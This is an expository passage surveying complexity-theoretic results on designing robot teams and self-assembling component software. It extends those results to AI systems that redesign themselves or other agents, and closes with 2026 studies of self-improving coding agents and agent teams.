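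Wareham and colleagues argue that people face this difficulty too, because human brains have limited computational resources. They recommend giving operators only a few robots and a few options to consider over a short period. Limiting the operator to k interventions also helps if k is very small, but the known algorithms take roughly n^k steps. They proved that, if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true, no algorithm has an exponent that grows more slowly than k. OpenAI has since disproved that hypothesis, as the first section recounts, so the proof no longer rules out a better algorithm.

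### The brute-force objection

The algorithms for the tractable team cases use brute force, listing all possible designs and checking each one. This can take far too long even for a small world. The lane-divider example has 70 squares and two square-types, which allows up to 2^70 environments. A computer that checked a billion of them per second would need about 37,000 years.

Wareham raised this objection in 2015, calling the running times "ludicrously" impractical, and added that the parameters may not be small in practice. Part of the reply is that the running-time estimates are looser than they need to be. Wareham looked for the smallest sets of parameters that make the problems tractable, and keeping a set small often means replacing a parameter with a loose upper bound. In the single-robot model, for example, a robot that distinguishes two square-types can have at most 64 layers. A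 running time stated in terms of square-types alone has to allow for 64 layers, even if the robot has ten. Including the number of layers as another parameter could give a much better estimate.

Wareham also replies that researchers often find much faster algorithms once they know that a problem is fixed-parameter tractable. He therefore describes the brute-force algorithms as "promissory notes" for practical ones. The swarm-control paper supports this with the history of Vertex Cover, the problem of choosing k points in a network so that every line has a chosen point on at least one end. The part of the running time that grows steeply with k was 2^k·k^(2k+2) in an early algorithm, and researchers reduced it to 1.2738^k over the next 20 years. For k = 10, it fell from about 10^25 to about 11.

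Such progress has been made on Vertex Cover, but several groups of researchers worked on that problem over a long period, and robot teams may lack the structure that made the improvements possible. In their 2022 paper on sensing, Wareham and Vardy reported that all known fixed-parameter algorithms for their team problems still used brute force. They were unsure whether better ones existed.

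## Self-modifying software and the automated design of AI systems

Some software has to redesign itself while it runs, because conditions change faster than programmers can respond. Wareham and de Haan studied one kind, the emergent software system, which Barry Porter and colleagues developed. Such a system assembles itself from a library of components and then keeps changing its composition to improve a reward score, such as response time. Porter and colleagues built a working web server this way from a library of 30 components. Its learning algorithm starts by trying every possible composition, and they did not design it for systems with thousands of them.

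### Creating and adapting a system

Each component provides one or more services and may require others. A system is complete when it has a component for every service that its components require. The requirements for the whole system are a list of inputs, each with its correct output. Wareham and de Haan define two problems:

- **Creation.** The input consists of the requirements, a library, a base component to start from and a reward function. The task is to find the system with the best reward among those that meet the requirements, or to report that there is none.
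- **Adaptation.** The input also includes a system that already meets the requirements. The task is again to find the one with the best reward.

Their worked example has five requirements and ten components. The base component needs a main component, which comes in two versions. Version 1 sends each input to one of three procedures, and version 2 sends every input to the same procedure. Each procedure needs a set of output rules, and the library has four sets, A to D. Version 1 therefore allows 4^3 = 64 systems and version 2 allows 4, for a total of 68.

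Only 8 of the 68 meet the requirements, and all of them use version 1. Three of the required inputs go to the first procedure, where only A gives the right outputs. The other two go to the third procedure, where both C and D work. No required input reaches the second procedure, so it can have any of the four sets, which gives 1 × 4 × 2 = 8 systems. All eight have the same number of components. If the reward is for short code, the best system uses D for both the second and third procedures, because D consists of a single line. (Wareham and de Haan name C, but in their listing C is a longer way to produce the same output.)

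### Why no algorithm solves either problem in general

Trying all 68 systems works here because each one finishes running. In general, a component can contain loops and may run forever. Wareham and de Haan use this to prove that no algorithm, however slow, solves either problem correctly on all inputs.

The proof is a reduction from the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program M ever stops on a given input x. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this in every case. For creation, Wareham and de Haan construct a library with a single component, which runs M on x and then outputs 1, and they require only that the system output 1. The only system that can be built from this library meets the requirement exactly when M stops on x, so an algorithm for creation would solve the halting problem.

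For adaptation, the starting system must already work. It has three components and outputs 1 without running M. The library also allows a system with two components, one of which runs M first. If fewer components are rewarded, the two-component system is better, but it works only if M stops. An algorithm that always found the best system would again solve the halting problem. Padding the starting system with useless lines of code gives the same result when shorter code is rewarded.

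### Systems that always finish quickly

Wareham and de Haan next consider only systems that run in polynomial time, which makes any candidate quick to check. Creation and adaptation are still NP-hard. The reduction from Dominating Set resembles the maze reduction for a single robot, with required inputs instead of columns. The four-point path a-b-c-d gives four required inputs, one for each point. Each input switches on the variables for its point and that point's neighbours. The system has room for k components, each of which checks one variable, and it outputs 1 if at least one check succeeds. It has to output 1 on every required input. Two components that check the variables for b and c are enough when k = 2, but no single component is enough when k = 1.

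In the adaptation version, the starting system checks every point's variable, so it works but is larger than necessary. For the four-point path, the starting system has six components and 52 lines of code, while the best has four components and 34 lines. Finding the smallest system means finding the smallest dominating set.

Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a system within any constant factor of the best, whether the goal is to minimize the number of components or the length of the code. For example, under the same assumption, no such algorithm can guarantee a system with at most 100 times the smallest possible number of components. The same is true of creating a system.

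Accepting any improvement, however small, does not make adaptation easier in the worst case, at least when the reward is for using few components. Wareham and de Haan construct inputs in which every working system that is better than the current one corresponds to a dominating set of size k, so finding even a slightly better system is as hard as Dominating Set. They suggest that modest improvements may be easier to find with other reward functions.

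### What helps, and whether adapting is easier

Some combinations of restrictions make both problems tractable. The depth of a system in this table is the length of its longest chain of components that call one another:

| What is small | Creation and adaptation |
|---|---|
| Alternative components per service, components in the finished system | Tractable |
| Alternative components per service, services each component requires, depth | Tractable |
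| Services in the library, components in the library | Tractable |
| Services in the library, components in the finished system, services each component requires, depth | Intractable |
| Components in the library, alternative components per service, depth | Intractable |

Creating or adapting a system remains hard even when the library of components is small, because one component can provide many services and so appear in many places in the system. Creation is NP-hard even with three components in the library, and adaptation is NP-hard even with five.

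As with robot teams, the algorithms for the tractable cases use brute force, and the running-time estimates are very loose. In the worked example, the estimate based on alternatives, required services and depth allows for about 4 × 10^56 systems, but there are only 68.

Wareham and de Haan see "circumstantial evidence" that adapting a system is easier than creating one. They proved that creation is hard for every reward function, but most of their hardness results for adaptation cover only the two rewards for small systems. Porter's software also stores a list of all the working systems it finds during assembly. If this list is short, like the list of eight in the example, adaptation only requires searching it, so a slow creation phase could make every later adaptation fast.

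This does not work for every library. Wareham and de Haan proved that, for an artificial reward function, no stored information of polynomial size is always enough for fast adaptation, unless a standard conjecture of complexity theory is false. But adaptation has a practical advantage, because the current system still meets the requirements if the search for a better one fails.

Designing software can be intractable even when there is no reward to optimize. Wareham and Sweers (2022), in *Exploring Viable Algorithmic Options For Automatically Creating and Reconfiguring Component-based Software Systems*, considered programs that consist of simple if-then tests on true-or-false variables and only have to meet their requirements. A designer can create or reconfigure a program by writing code from scratch, choosing components from a library, or choosing components and editing them. All six of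 these problems are intractable. Reconfiguring a program by writing new code or editing components is hard even if there is only one new requirement. But all six problems become fixed-parameter tractable if the program has few input variables, much as a robot is easier to adapt if it can distinguish few kinds of square.

### From software design to AI that designs AI

Wareham and his co-authors write about robots and component-based software. In these papers they draw no conclusion about general-purpose AI systems that improve themselves or build other AI systems. One can extend their results to such systems with an argument that has three premises:

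1. An AI system that modifies itself or designs other AI systems has to solve design problems like these.
2. If P ≠ NP, no fast method solves these problems correctly on every input, even in very simple models.
3. P ≠ NP.

Therefore, no AI designer, however intelligent, can be both fast and correct on every case, because an AI program is an algorithm and the theorems cover all algorithms. Quantum computers would probably not change this, since theorists believe that such machines cannot solve NP-hard problems in polynomial time.

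Wareham and his co-authors proved the second premise for their models, and the third is unproven but widely believed. The first is the weakest. It fits a general-purpose designer that accepts any set of requirements and any library, since such a designer might receive the hard inputs, but it fits less well when an AI system is trying to improve one particular agent. NP-hardness is a property of an infinite family of inputs and doesn't imply that any particular input is hard. For each input there is a trivial program that prints the correct answer, although finding that program may be hard. An AI system could go through a long series of improvements without meeting a hard case.

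The premise also fits the assembly of components better than the training of a neural network on data. In 2024, Iris van Rooij, Ronald de Haan and four other researchers argued, without Wareham, that learning human-like AI from data is intractable. According to *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), their proof fails because it allows the data to have any distribution that a computer can sample in polynomial time, not just the distribution of human behaviour.

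The theorems also leave open how a designer that cannot be both fast and correct on every case will fail, which matters greatly for safety. A fast designer can avoid ever delivering a faulty design if it checks each candidate and sometimes reports that it has found nothing. Or it can always deliver a design and sometimes be wrong.

### When checking is hard too

A designer can reject faulty designs only if it can check them. If programs may run forever, no general method can check them, because of the halting problem. Verifying a robot team is NP-hard even when the robots are identical and have no memory. In such cases, a designer may produce a good design without being able to confirm that it is good.

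In the 2022 paper on teams, Wareham points out that verification and design are intractable even when robots move and sense without error in a fully visible world, so uncertainty is not the only source of difficulty. He wants researchers to investigate the other sources, particularly if both tasks must be fast and correct "when fully automated without human oversight". This is a reason for caution about full automation. Human overseers face the same limits and may not be able to do the checking either, but they could refuse to use a design that nobody has managed to check.

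### Are real cases hard?

Real design problems may rarely resemble the inputs constructed for a hardness proof. Wareham conceded in 2015 that his results may be "irrelevant" to methods in use, depending on the robots, the situations and what counts as practical. Wareham and de Haan take the success of real emergent software as proof that fast, correct methods are possible in some circumstances. They call their results "interim guidelines" and invite software engineers to "break" them by suggesting realistic restrictions that would make the problems tractable. They also say they could not address all the concerns Porter raised in his comments.

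Wareham and Sweers reject the view "if we have methods that work in practice, who needs theory?" as "short-sighted at best and dangerous at worst". They warn, as Wareham's paper on swarms does, that a method may depend on a restriction that nobody has identified, and break down when new inputs violate it. Wareham and his co-authors expect the damage to be greatest in fully automatic systems, where there may be no programmer to notice the change.

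### AI systems that redesign agents

By late 2026, AI systems were redesigning agents with considerable success. In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, Ren, Rong and colleagues (November 2026) described ELITE, a method by which a coding agent rewrites its own program. The agent's score on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software engineering tasks, rose from 60.0% to 85.6%. Two earlier methods, the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Huxley-Gödel Machine, reached 86.7% and 88.3%, but they tested modified agents on tasks to decide which ones to develop further. ELITE ran no such tests and finished 8.8 times faster than the first and 3.2 times faster than the second.

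In *Evolving Agent Teams* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026), a supervisor agent redesigns whole teams of coding agents. It watches a team, diagnoses why progress has stalled, and changes the agents' roles, how they work together and how they store what they have learned. In one case, three successive teams ignored a useful recommendation because it was only in an earlier team's report. The supervisor created a role for combining past findings and required later teams to read the result.

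The team had to write a graphics-chip program that carries out one step of running the language model DeepSeek-V3. Cao and colleagues compared its speed with that of an expert-written program on 47 workloads from real use. A single coding agent reached 0.51 times the expert program's speed, and the evolving team reached 0.74 times on the same budget. With a larger budget and more than 100 team configurations, the evolving team averaged 1.21 times the expert program's speed and was faster on 36 of the 47 workloads.

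It is less clear how much of this came from the reorganization. Cao and colleagues ran a team with four fixed roles only once, and they give its speed as 0.31 in one place and 0.55 in another. They ran the main comparisons twice and reported the better result.

These successes are compatible with the theorems, because neither method guarantees the best possible design or any improvement on the next problem. The rewritten coding agent still fails about one benchmark task in seven, and the evolving team's program is slower than the expert one on 11 workloads. The evolving team's task was also easy to check, since one can test a program's output and time it. The results are evidence that many design problems of practical interest are not the hard ones. They are weaker evidence about unfamiliar problems, because researchers choose benchmark tasks with clear, testable answers.

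Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada (2026), in *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search*, found that self-improving coding agents spend most of their running time evaluating modified versions of themselves. Their method uses a language model to compare the proposed changes in pairs, and runs full tests only on the most promising ones. This saves time, but the model's judgement may be wrong.

Such judgement can be the weak point. In *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together*, Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) had teams of three language models learn how to organize their discussions. On mathematics and physics problems, one team answered 66.7% correctly, compared with 48.8% for its best member. On benchmarks of knowledge and logic, another team produced at least one correct answer for 87.9% of the problems but chose a correct final answer for only 72.8%. Across eight benchmarks, teams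 gained most over their best member where correct reasoning was easiest to tell from incorrect reasoning.

Passing tests also does not show that an agent has become better in general. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, recommend comparing the updated agent with a frozen copy of the original, under the same conditions and on tasks not used in the update, and reporting what the updated agent does worse. Such a comparison could reveal that a method relies on a hidden restriction, but only if some of the new tasks violate that restriction.
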